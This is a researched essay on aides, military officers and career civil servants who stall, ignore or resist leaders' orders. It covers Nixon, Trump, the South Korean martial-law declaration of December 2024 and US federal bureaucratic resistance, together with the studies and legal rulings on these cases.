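Missed deadlines were common in Trump's first term too. By August 2017, 52 deadlines set by his orders and memoranda had come due, and The Intercept's *Trump's Inability to Hit His Own Deadlines Is Becoming Darkly Comical* (2017) could confirm that agencies had met 23 of them, or 44%. As with the Stanford audits, the true figure may be higher, because agencies may have met others without reporting it. Reporters noted that summer that agencies faced no real penalty for being late, except perhaps an angry phone call from the president.

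An administration can deliver a report late and still advance its wider agenda. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Project 2025 Executive Action Tracker* follows the administration's progress through Project 2025, a conservative plan for government from the Heritage Foundation. The Center, which opposes the plan, counted 283 of 532 recommended actions (53%) as started or finished within a year of the inauguration. These actions are not executive orders, and starting one is much easier than finishing it, but the count suggests that the administration was making progress.

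The administration's account is more favorable. The White House's *Trump Administration Delivers Record-Setting Results Through Executive Action* (2026) claims historic results in 21 months. At 180 days, Biden's White House also reported complete success, but outside researchers could confirm only 71% of it.

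## Direct orders that aides and commanders did not carry out: Nixon, Trump and Yoon

Presidents also give orders aloud to one person in private. The public usually learns that an aide ignored such an order from later testimony, a memoir or a recording. The known cases are a biased sample, because aides are more likely to talk about saving the president from a terrible idea than about doing something shameful on request.

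### Nixon and the orders Haldeman sat on

Richard Nixon, president from 1969 to 1974, gave many of his angriest orders to his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. In his memoir *The Ends of Power* (1978), Haldeman wrote that he did not act on orders he thought petty or vindictive, such as a demand for round-the-clock surveillance of a senator who had criticised the Vietnam War. If Nixon asked about an order, Haldeman told him he was working on it. Eventually Nixon would guess that Haldeman had done nothing and agree that this was for the best.

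Haldeman published this after a jury convicted him for his part in the Watergate cover-up, so he had a motive to present himself as a restraining influence. But he was not the only one of Nixon's men to admit to slow-walking orders. In September 1970 Palestinian militants hijacked several airliners and held the passengers hostage in Jordan. Nixon telephoned his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and told him to bomb the hijackers. Laird said the weather was bad. According to PBS, he later admitted that he had opposed any military action and used the weather as an excuse.

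The weather was a good excuse because Laird knew much more than Nixon about whether the aircraft could fly, and nobody could blame him for it. He may also have been right about the bombing. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Combined Washington Special Actions Group and Review Group Meeting* record that senior officials, including Laird's deputy, thought a military rescue was not feasible except as "a move of desperation". An air strike, which they were not discussing, would hardly have been safer for the hostages.

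Nixon's best-documented order that nobody carried out was to burgle the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In June 1971 newspapers began to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Nixon heard that Brookings had related files in its safe. The Miller Center's *Blow the Safe and Get It* (2025) transcribes a conversation on 17 June in which he told his aides to send a covert team to get them. On 30 June he told Haldeman to "just break in", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tapes Said to Reveal Nixon Break-In Order*. The next day he asked whether anyone had raided Brookings overnight. "No, sir, they didn't," Haldeman replied, according to the Miller Center's *Richard M. Nixon and H. R. “Bob” Haldeman on 1 July 1971* (2023). Nixon banged the desk and repeated the order.

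There is no evidence that anyone ever broke into Brookings. Nixon had given the order at least three times in two weeks and had checked on it, so it was more than a passing mood. Nor was Haldeman shocked by dirty tricks. By the Miller Center's account, he had himself suggested blackmailing Nixon's predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, at the meeting on 17 June. John Dean, the White House counsel, testified to the Senate in 1973 that he had flown to California to stop a plan to burgle Brookings under cover of a fire. But a secret White House unit did commit a burglary in September 1971, when it broke into the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the papers.

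### The order that Malek carried out

Two days after he banged the desk about Brookings, Nixon gave Haldeman another order, and this time he got what he asked for. Unemployment had fallen from 6.2% to 5.6% in June 1971, but Harold Goldstein of the Bureau of Labor Statistics told Congress that he could not say how much of the fall was real, according to the Miller Center's *President Nixon on Jews in the government*. Nixon was furious, and in a conversation on 3 July, transcribed in University of Virginia Press' *Richard Nixon and H. R. “Bob” Haldeman on 3 July 1971*, he and Haldeman discussed whether the officials responsible were Jewish. Nixon wanted the White House personnel chief, Fred Malek, to look into it.

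On 27 July Malek reported that 13 of the bureau's 35 top officials were Jewish (Los Angeles Times, *GOP Official Drew Up List on Jews*, 1988). According to The Forward, three of the 13 were then moved to other jobs. Malek later called it "a weird request" in an oral history quoted in Slate (2011). He admitted to the count but not the transfers, although one of his memos confirms that the White House planned them.

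This evidence is better than recollection because the tape records the order and the memos record the result. It also counts against the idea that Nixon's aides filtered out his worst impulses. Haldeman, his chief of staff, received both orders in the same week. Burgling Brookings was a serious crime that needed several people and could easily go wrong, while counting Jewish officials needed only one man, a staff list and about three weeks. Malek was already working on the bureau. Memos from the White House (1971) show him reporting to Haldeman in March on a request Haldeman had made 12 days earlier. Haldeman and Malek seem to have resisted orders that were dangerous to carry out, and this order, though wrong, was not dangerous to them.

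### Trump's first term and the Mueller report

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, also examined whether Donald Trump had tried to obstruct the investigation. He concluded in 2019 that Trump's efforts to influence it had mostly failed, mainly because the people around him "declined to carry out orders or accede to his requests" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Time after time, Trump’s team refused to follow his orders*, 2019). Most of these people were Trump's own choices rather than career officials.

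In June 2017 Trump telephoned the White House counsel, Don McGahn, from Camp David and told him to have Mueller removed. McGahn decided to resign rather than do it. Newspapers later reported that he had threatened to quit, but in the report that the U.S. Department of Justice released, Mueller found that McGahn had told colleagues, not Trump, that he was going to resign. McGahn stayed in his job, and when he next saw Trump, the president did not ask whether he had followed through. Trump later pressed McGahn to deny the newspaper story, and McGahn refused.

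Two days after calling McGahn, Trump dictated a message to Corey Lewandowski, his former campaign manager, who did not work for the government. Lewandowski was to tell the attorney general, Jeff Sessions, to limit the investigation to interference in future elections. A month later Trump asked about the message, and Lewandowski said he would deliver it soon. He then handed it to Rick Dearborn, a senior White House official. Dearborn was uncomfortable with the task and never delivered the message, but instead of openly refusing, he told Lewandowski that he had handled it.

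Trump also told Reince Priebus, his chief of staff, to get Sessions to resign. Priebus did not carry out the order. He warned Trump that other top Justice Department officials would resign too, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Mueller*.

The evidence for these accounts is fairly strong, because witnesses gave them to federal investigators, whom it is a crime to lie to, and some had taken notes at the time. But all of the witnesses had reason to stress their reluctance, since an aide who admitted going along with an attempt to obstruct justice might have been admitting to a crime. The Anchorage Daily News (2019) points out that Trump's advisers rarely challenged him and often did what he wanted, and that their explicit refusals came when he pushed them close to breaking the law.

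Trump had more success when he didn't need aides to carry out his orders. He fired FBI director James Comey in May 2017, and Comey lost his job the same day. But the firing led to Mueller's appointment eight days later. The self-executing orders Neustadt described had similarly taken effect but disappointed the presidents who gave them.

The most famous story from Trump's first term has weaker support. In *Fear* (2018), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that Gary Cohn, Trump's chief economic adviser, took a letter from the president's desk in September 2017 to stop him signing it. The letter would have pulled the United States out of its trade agreement with South Korea. Woodward printed a copy, so the letter evidently existed, but his account of what happened to it rests on unnamed sources. Cohn later said the book did not accurately portray his experience at the White House, without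 saying which parts were wrong. Even if Cohn did take the letter, Trump could have asked for another copy. The two countries revised the agreement in 2018 and kept it. Removing the letter may have given other people time to change Trump's mind, or he may never have been very committed to leaving.

James Jeffrey, Trump's special envoy for Syria, had signed a letter opposing Trump's candidacy in 2016. In December 2018 Trump announced that he was withdrawing American troops from Syria, and in 2019 he agreed to leave about 200. In Defense One's *Outgoing Syria Envoy Admits Hiding US Troop Numbers; Praises Trump’s Mideast Record* (2020), Jeffrey said that he and his colleagues were "always playing shell games" to obscure how many troops were there. Middle East Eye's *Outgoing US Syria envoy says he hid troop numbers from Trump* reports that the real number was "a lot more" than 200.

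Jeffrey's confession is more believable because people rarely admit to misleading a president who is still in office, but it is vague. He gave no figure, and as a diplomat he did not command the troops. He also said that advisers had repeatedly persuaded Trump to keep a small force in Syria, so part of the gap came from arguments that Trump knew about and accepted. The concealed part is more troubling than Haldeman's delays, because Nixon could ask again about an order Haldeman was delaying, while Trump had no reason to ask about troops he believed had left.

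### Yoon's orders on 3 December 2024

At 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. He banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority. The constitution lets the Assembly end martial law by a vote of a majority of its 300 members, so Yoon's plan would fail if 151 of them could get into the chamber and vote to end it.

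Yoon's ministers had little chance to stop him. He called 11 of them to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he had announced his decision without asking for their views (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against him, partly for denying ministers their right to deliberate and for falsifying the proclamation to hide this.

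Helicopters carrying troops to the Assembly needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. The army asked at 10.46 p.m. According to I-CONnect, Kim refused three times because the army would not clearly explain the purpose of the flight, and the troops arrived only at 11.40. This may have been the most effective resistance that night, although it barely looked like resistance because Kim was asking a routine question. He withheld what Pressman and Wildavsky call a clearance for less than an hour.

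The police did more of what Yoon wanted. He called the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed over the fence and others never got in, according to the Constitutional Court's judgment, as published in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

As lawmakers gathered inside, Yoon called Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, the head of the Army Special Warfare Command, on a secure phone. Kwak told parliament a week later that Yoon had ordered him to break down the door and drag the people out, as The Asia Business Daily's *Special Warfare Commander* reports. Yoon's lawyer said the president had never used such words, according to The Korea Times (2024). The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, claimed that he had told commanders to bring out *yowon* (personnel) and that they had confused the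 word with *uiwon* (lawmakers), according to The Korea Times (2025). The Constitutional Court accepted that Yoon had given the order.

Early accounts, such as one in Small Wars Journal (2024), praised Kwak for defying the order to drag lawmakers out. But one of his brigade commanders later testified that Kwak had called him between 12.50 and 1 a.m., passed on the order, and told him to cut off the electricity if necessary, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*. Both accounts may be partly true, since a general can pass on an order and then do little to enforce it.

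Another general, Lee Jin-woo of the Capital Defense Command, told the Constitutional Court that he had considered it an order from his commander-in-chief and had no chance to think about whether it was legal (China Daily, 2025). Lee told Colonel Cho Seong-hyun to enter the building and pull out the members. Cho became famous for telling his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025 for refusing unlawful orders.

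In August 2026 prosecutors charged Cho Seong-hyeon with taking part in the insurrection. According to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*, they had evidence that he first told his units to leave their guns in the vehicles, take batons and remove the people inside. He did not tell them to wait at the bridge until about 1 a.m. In his defence, Cho says he thought it was a counter-terrorism drill and was deliberately passive to avoid a clash, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. An earlier special prosecutor had judged his conduct passive or a refusal and decided not to charge him.

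The Assembly also voted at about 1 a.m. All 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*. Soldiers would have had to remove 40 of the 190 to prevent a majority. If the times are right, Cho's order to wait may have done more to prevent a fight with the crowd than to save the vote. Yoon lifted martial law at 4.30 a.m.

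### What the Korean courts found

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It heard 16 witnesses, writes Hong in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. The court credited the National Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law to resistance by citizens and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, but held that this did not make Yoon's conduct less serious. It did not try to separate the two causes, and probably could not have, because troops hesitated partly on account of the unarmed people standing in their way, as The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader* describes.

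On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), the court held that declaring martial law unlawfully is not in itself insurrection, and that Yoon's decisive act was sending the army to stop the Assembly from working. Yoon has appealed, and prosecutors want the death penalty. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

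The court also sentenced the defence minister to 30 years and Cho Ji-ho, the police chief, to 12, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026). Cho's lawyers had argued in his separate impeachment case that he defied Yoon three times, by doing nothing after hearing the plan in advance, ignoring a request to help arrest politicians, and refusing to detain lawmakers (The Asia Business Daily). The Constitutional Court still removed him from office in December 2025 because he had "actively disrupted" the Assembly's work (Newsday, 2025). The criminal court acquitted two lesser defendants because prosecutors had not shown that they knew and shared Yoon's purpose (Just Security).

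After these judgments, officers who get such a phone call know that half-hearted obedience can still mean prison. If Colonel Cho is convicted, they will also know that changing their minds partway through may not be enough to avoid it. That would be a bad incentive if it persuaded officers who had already passed on an unlawful order that they had nothing to gain by stopping.

### Why the orders stalled

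Most of these orders were only spoken. An aide who ignores a spoken order leaves no written record of an order that was not carried out, and often nobody else but the leader knows about it. But a leader can also use the lack of a document to deny the order. The Korean defence minister based his defence on a single syllable, and Trump denied ever telling McGahn to have Mueller removed. Malek's assignment, by contrast, produced written reports, so Haldeman would have noticed if none had arrived.

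Leaders also forget their orders or calm down, though it is hard to know how often this happened. If Nixon was relieved that Haldeman had done nothing, then some of his orders were outbursts more than decisions, and counting them as failures of implementation would be misleading. But an aide who relies on the leader forgetting takes a risk. Nixon asked about Brookings the next day, and Trump asked Lewandowski about his message a month later.

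The law gave aides another reason to resist. In the model where an official resists when c > p × F, part of c, the cost of obeying, can be the danger of a prison sentence. Let b be everything else the official dislikes about the order, q the chance that a court later punishes him for carrying it out, and S the severity of that punishment. He then resists when

b + q × S > p × F

Suppose b is 2 and p × F is 10. If the order is plainly legal, q is zero and he obeys. If S is 100 and q is 0.1, the left side rises to 12 and he resists. This fits the Mueller cases, in which aides who normally did what Trump wanted refused orders of doubtful legality. The calculation also explains why a leader might want more compliant lawyers. After martial law, Korean prosecutors charged the defence ministry's legal affairs director with neglecting his duty by failing to give the minister necessary legal advice.

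How much a delay achieves depends on whether the order has a deadline. Yoon had about two and a half hours between his broadcast and the vote, so holding up the helicopters for part of an hour could have made a difference. Trump's order to get rid of Sessions had no deadline, so after Priebus put it off in July 2017, Trump could still force Sessions out in November 2018. The 16-month delay still helped Mueller, who finished his investigation the following March.

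### What happens when the leader finds someone else

A leader whose aide refuses an order can ask another aide. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, who was next in line, fired Cox that evening. The press called it the Saturday Night Massacre, and Priebus feared a repeat of it in 2017. The refusals still hurt Nixon because they helped cause a public outcry that forced him to accept a new prosecutor.

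A leader who can replace aides needs only one to agree, whereas the Oakland jobs programme needed the agreement of every participant. Even if each candidate independently has a 0.9 chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of seven agrees is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 0.52. A leader who picks people because he expects them to agree will need far fewer than seven.

Trump had more willing people around him in his second term. In 2025 he made Pam Bondi, who had defended him at his first impeachment trial, attorney general, and his former criminal defence lawyer, Todd Blanche, her deputy. That September a federal prosecutor in Virginia, Erik Siebert, doubted there was enough evidence to charge two of Trump's opponents, James Comey and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. Trump had nominated Siebert but now said he wanted him out, and Siebert left on 19 September. The next day Trump publicly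 urged Bondi to act. Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide who had been one of Trump's personal lawyers and had never been a prosecutor, took over Siebert's office. A grand jury indicted Comey on 25 September.

In 2017 Trump had spent months trying to get aides to deliver messages about one investigation. In 2025 he overcame the reluctance inside his administration by pressing for a prosecution in public and removing the official who stood in the way. But in November 2025 a judge dismissed the cases against Comey and James, ruling that Halligan's appointment was unlawful.

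In August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The Forward compared the firing to Nixon's campaign against the bureau's Jewish officials. Trump announced the firing online, whereas Nixon had worked in secret through Haldeman and Malek and settled for a few transfers.

A few prominent cases cannot show how often Trump's second-term aides have refused him in private. It took a special counsel with the power to compel testimony to uncover what McGahn and Dearborn had done. But Trump's pardons have probably made refusal less likely. On his first day back in office, he granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, which gave his supporters some reason to hope that he would protect them too. In the model, this lowers q for federal crimes. If q falls from 0.1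 to 0.01 in the earlier example, the left side falls from 12 to 3, and the official obeys.

Even loyal aides can act on their own. In July 2025 the Pentagon paused some weapons shipments to Ukraine, and CNN reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not told the White House beforehand. Trump said he did not know who had ordered the pause, and shipments soon resumed.

Yoon's officials may have tried to choose commanders in advance. Prosecutors allege that in 2024 the head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, had his staff review generals on the assumption that the commanders who would lead the martial-law operation would keep their posts. They say he also kept generals who opposed martial law from winning promotion, according to Financial News. If this is true, the screening partly worked. The top commanders sent their troops and passed on the order to remove lawmakers.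 The operation met resistance from lower ranks, including a colonel who controlled the airspace, another who stopped his men at a bridge, and soldiers who were slow to push through a crowd. Replacing all of these people is much harder than replacing a White House counsel, and writers on AI often use the episode to argue that governments should not give such jobs to machines.

Yoon had more success with an operation that needed fewer people. Before he declared martial law, the military sent drones into North Korea. An appeal court found that he had approved the flights to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, and sentenced him to 23 years in prison on 4 December 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). A small specialised unit could fly the drones without facing a crowd or knowing the flights'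 real purpose. North Korea did not attack, so Yoon declared martial law without that pretext.

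## Civil servants who resist from within: American federal agencies, 2017–2026

Nixon and Trump had chosen most of the aides who ignored their orders, but presidents do not choose the career officials who hold more than 99% of federal civilian jobs. Some of these officials practise what Rosemary O'Leary calls guerrilla government, working against their superiors' wishes, usually in secret. She met her first guerrilla at 28, when she managed 50 people at a state environmental agency. Her boss yelled at her to fire her most creative employee, who had been leaking data and attacking the governor's water policies at evening hearings.

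Guerrillas stall, don't carry out orders they think unfair, and don't correct their superiors' mistakes. They can also read an instruction so narrowly that following it changes little. Outside the office, they leak to reporters, build ties with members of Congress, and ghost-write letters and testimony for interest groups that agree with them. Their motives also vary. O'Leary's cases include Chiune Sugihara, a Japanese diplomat in Lithuania who secretly signed thousands of visas for Jewish refugees during the Second World War, but she also mentions officials who delay a permit out of spite.

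### The forester who helped sue his own agency

In 1970 Claude Ferguson was in charge of the Hoosier National Forest in Indiana. A motorcyclist named John Buffalo marked out a 100-mile trail through it without permission and held a race. Ferguson filmed the torn-up paths and trampled young trees, and the next year he told the organisers they could not come back. He moved to a staff job in 1971, after marrying a colleague, and his successor, Donald Girton, decided to open part of the forest to off-road vehicles. *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* (O'Leary, 2009) describes how Ferguson responded to that decision.

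Ferguson recalled that nobody at staff meetings supported the plan, and written comments from the public ran 20 to 1 against it. When Girton went ahead anyway, Ferguson submitted his objections through an environmental group. He then helped the Izaak Walton League, a conservation group he belonged to, write a formal appeal against the policy, at first hiding his role. In August 1974, before answering the appeal, the Forest Service began rushing to build the trails by mid-October. According to Ferguson, it paid for them illegally, with $34,000 meant for routine maintenance.

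Ferguson saw the new trails on a staff trip on 9 October and told the group he was "professionally sick". A week later the local paper printed the remark. The League sued on 19 October, using a sworn statement from Ferguson, and a federal court halted the trails five days later.

The Forest Service then tried to move Ferguson to Milwaukee. When he refused, it suspended him for two weeks and then fired him in February 1976, 18 months before he could retire. The firing put up to $300,000 of his pension at risk. At his appeal hearing that December, his lawyer took the agency's head of personnel for a walk around the block and described some of the evidence Ferguson's side planned to present. Ferguson got his full retirement benefits, backdated to his dismissal. The Forest Service later stopped allowing off-road vehicles in the forest.

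Most of this account comes from Ferguson. The lawsuit never went to trial, so no court made a final ruling on whether the trails were illegal, although Girton publicly admitted to some deviations. Ferguson's secret efforts achieved less than his open ones. The appeal he helped write did not stop construction, while his signed statement helped stop it within days. But he lost his job only after he went public. O'Leary finds that officials turn to guerrilla methods when they expect speaking up to harm them more than working in secret, as the p × F model would predict.

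### How common it is

Civil servants who resist covertly are hard to count because they try not to be noticed. The sociologist Jaime Kucinskas interviewed career civil servants during and after Trump's first term, and a 2023 article she wrote with Yvonne Zylan draws on 127 interviews with people in middle and senior jobs. Her 2025 book, according to The Living Library's *The Loyalty Trap*, recounts some covert resistance but mainly argues that the professional culture of the civil service keeps government stable in normal times and leaves officials badly prepared for a president like Trump. These officials felt bound both to stay nonpartisan and to comply with political directives. "They were incredibly confused," Kucinskas said of her interviewees in a lecture described in Leiden University's *Interviews with over 100 civil servants under Trump reveal worrying picture* (2025). The Niskanen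 Center, in an interview with her, introduced her subject as "the resistance, or lack thereof".

These interviews are good evidence of how officials reasoned, but they cannot show what share resisted. Kucinskas said the political climate shaped who took part, according to The Scarlet & Black's *The Loyalty Trap*.

In 2020 Gary Hollibaugh, Matthew Miles and Chad Newswander published an experiment on what makes officials rebel. They gave federal employees hypothetical cases and varied the details at random, as Federal Times' *Dear Bureaucrat* (2019) explains. If people are more willing to resist when somebody might get hurt, the researchers can attribute the difference to that risk. The answers depended on many things, including whether the official thought the order was good policy and the status of the person who gave it. *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021)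 summarizes the experiment and adds the likelihood of harm, the likelihood of punishment, and whether the order violated the official's ethical standards.

Schuster and colleagues also ran their own survey of more than 1,700 federal public servants in Brazil in 2017. Michel Temer had become president after the impeachment of his elected predecessor, and a month before the survey a recording had emerged in which he appeared to engage in bribery. Some polls put his approval rating at 3%. To find out which officials would resist such a government, the researchers measured public service motivation, which combines compassion, commitment to public values, attraction to public service and willingness to make sacrifices for it. Officials who scored higher were more inclined to object to policies they thought were against the public interest, to sabotage them, and to leave. The researchers conclude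 that such resistance has "an expiration date", because the officials most willing to resist are also the most likely to want to leave.

Both surveys record what people say they would do, and neither has data on what respondents did when a real order arrived. The answers may overstate resistance, because it is easy to tell a researcher that you would leak a document, and officials who think of themselves as public-spirited may also like to think of themselves as brave. They may also understate it, because an official who is stalling an order has a good reason to keep quiet about it.

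### What happens to contracts when the president changes

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) matched federal personnel files from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million people. The party balance among career staff hardly changed when the presidency passed from one party to the other, so at any given time many officials work for a president they probably voted against.

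The researchers then studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, who award and supervise contracts, and about 1.08 million of their contracts. They compared each officer's results under a president of her own party with her results under a president of the other party, so the comparison does not depend on whether members of one party are generally better at the job.

| Contracts | Average overrun or delay | Extra when the president is from the other party |
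|---|---|---|
| Cost, all contracts | 18.6% | 1.1 points |
| Cost, under $25,000 | 11.6% | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Cost, $25,000 or more | 28.2% | 1.8 points |
| Delay, contracts expected to last at least 148 days | 39.7% | 1.7 points |

On a $1 million contract, a mismatch would add about $18,000 to an overrun that averages about $282,000. The effect was about the same size when Obama replaced Bush as when Trump replaced Obama.

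Mismatched officers did not have more contracts or harder ones, and their promotions depended on performance no more or less than usual. The researchers therefore suspect low morale. In 5.6 million responses to a survey of federal employees, they found that groups with more Democrats reported working harder, and identifying more with their agency's mission, under Democratic presidents. This evidence is weaker because the survey is anonymous and does not ask about party, so the researchers had to estimate each person's politics from sex, minority status and department.

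Low morale seems to explain Spenkuch and colleagues' results better than sabotage does, though they did not test for sabotage separately. A saboteur would presumably target the president's favourite projects, but these overruns occur in ordinary contracts for services and building works, and no single department accounts for them. Mismatched officers' contracts were also no more likely to be terminated, and termination would harm a programme much more than a slightly larger bill.

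Procurement is a poor place to look for sabotage, though, because a lawyer who drafts regulations has far more opportunity to damage a president's agenda than someone who buys cleaning services.

### Whether officials should resist

James Sherk, who worked on Trump's Domestic Policy Council from 2017 to 2021, thinks there was plenty of sabotage in policy work. He interviewed former political appointees for the America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp*, and they described career staff who withheld information, wrote unusable drafts or refused work they disliked. At the Department of Labor, about a dozen career staff said they needed a year to draft a regulation that Sherk thinks a competent private lawyer could have drafted in two to three weeks. He calculated that each would have been writing less than a line a day. At the health department, staff got around a hiring freeze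 by crossing out new employees' start dates and replacing them with the day before Trump took office.

Almost all of Sherk's sources felt thwarted, and he was their colleague. Some of his examples may be ordinary caution, since rushed regulations often fail in court. Others are harder to excuse. Education department staff told appointees that they no longer had certain documents, or that the people involved had left, then produced memos on the subject when a lawsuit required it. One labour department official repeatedly told Trump's appointees that they could never issue a rule without public comment, then signed such a rule on Joe Biden's first day. Sherk also concedes that faithful public servants were "either a majority or near-majority" in most agencies. That makes his account more believable, but it also makes his proposal to end job protection for all federal employees seem rather broad.

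White argues that voters can remove a president but not a career official. When officials block a lawful policy because they dislike it, they deny that policy to the people who voted for it. His Hoover Institution paper gives an example from the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017. Trump had campaigned on leaving the Paris climate agreement. An anonymous official told a newspaper that leaving was "a huge miscalculation" by the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, and that Pruitt had probably lost any ability to get career staff to carry out his agenda.

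The usual reply is that voters also elect Congress. Federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution, and the law protects most of them from punishment for refusing an order that would require them to break it. An official who refuses to spend money in a way Congress has forbidden therefore upholds one elected body's decision against another's. Ferguson could make this argument about the trails. But it does not justify the refusal of staff in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, reported by Sherk, to work on a discrimination case against Yale University. They objected that the case might end many race-based admissions policies, which is a disagreement about policy.

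Officials also know things their superiors do not. Ferguson was a forester and had seen what motorcycles did to the ground. O'Leary surveyed 216 current and former managers, and 213 thought dissent was essential to a healthy organisation if managers handled it properly. Sherk would probably agree, since he praises liberal officials who told conservative appointees what was wrong with a policy and then carried it out. Expertise is a strong reason to hear an official out but a much weaker reason to let her make the final decision, especially when the dispute is about what to value rather than what will happen.

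In Justice Connection's *Misconceptions About the Role of the Career DOJ Attorney*, former Justice Department lawyers write that the phrase "Deep State" has "no application" to their colleagues, who defended Trump's policies in court and then Biden's. Their account and Sherk's could both be true of different offices, because Sherk's main complaint about the department concerns the Civil Rights Division.

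Jennifer Nou, a law professor, wrote about "bureaucratic resistance from below" after the 2016 election. Civil servants can resist through methods ranging from delay and leaks to formal complaints and lawsuits, and it matters a great deal whether they do so openly or in secret. An official who objects openly leaves the leader in control, because the leader can argue, give the work to someone else or fire her. In the Yale case, appointees told the career deputy who ran the section to move the investigation along. The deputy disagreed with it but complied, with help from two lawyers from elsewhere. An official who stalls in secret takes the decision away from the leader, and nobody can correct her if she is wrong. Police officers who think a reform is misguided can use the same methods as foresters.

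Defenders of secrecy answer that open objectors get fired, as Ferguson was. The courts offer objectors some protection. In *Guerrilla Statesmanship*, Newswander argues that the First Amendment allows public employees to dissent on matters of public concern, and cites an appeals court that sided with Dill, who had opposed his superiors' recommendations. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the amendment does not cover what employees say as part of their official duties, and most disagreements with a superior arise in the course of those duties.

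Openly refusing to break the law is easy to defend, unlike secretly stalling a lawful policy. Resistance is harder to judge when nobody yet knows what is lawful, or when an official has objected openly and her superiors have ignored or punished her. Such cases are common, because courts often take years to rule.

### Staff cuts and loyalty questions

Trump's second administration tried to make resistance harder. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) describes a hiring freeze that ran from January to mid-October 2025 and a cap of one new employee for every four who left. An email headed "Fork in the Road" offered civilian staff paid leave until the end of September if they resigned. The government also fired about 25,000 probationary workers, most of them fairly new to their jobs. A court found the firings wrongful, and in August 2026 the government asked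 an appeals court to reverse the finding, arguing that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit* reports a settlement in principle in a separate dispute over layoffs during the 2025 government shutdown.

These cuts were a blunt way to deal with resistance, because whether an employee is on probation has nothing to do with her politics. The administration's changes to hiring were more selective. Agencies began asking job applicants four essay questions, including one about how they would advance the president's executive orders and priorities. Unions sued over what they call a loyalty question. Three months after a hearing on whether to block the questions, the judge had still not ruled, according to Wagner (2026), in *Unions urge court to force ruling in 'loyalty question' lawsuit*.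 The questions don't apply to current employees, and an applicant who plans to resist can still answer them well.

The administration has also fired career employees on the theory that Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, overrides their legal protections. In June 2026 a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a challenge to such firings, which is unusual because three judges normally decide (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the theory, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's case proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

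### Schedule Policy/Career

On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 career employees into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. The government can now fire them without giving a reason (Michigan Public, *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers*, 2026). Trump had tried an earlier version, Schedule F, at the end of his first term. The order describes the change as "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President", which is close to Sherk's argument. Sherk had also complained that dismissing someone can take years, and that agencies removed only a quarter of one percent of their tenured employees in 2020.

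Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's 229-page list, some held by several people. Almost all are at or above the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. The White House budget office listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in a workforce of over 74,000. Many of the jobs involve managing budgets, purchasing or staff rather than making policy, and the list includes epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

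The personnel office had originally expected to move about 50,000 people. Bednar suspects that the administration started with senior managers because moving them is easiest to defend in court, and that it will move others if it wins. Even 8,000 is a large addition to the fewer than 4,000 political appointees whom presidents could already dismiss at will.

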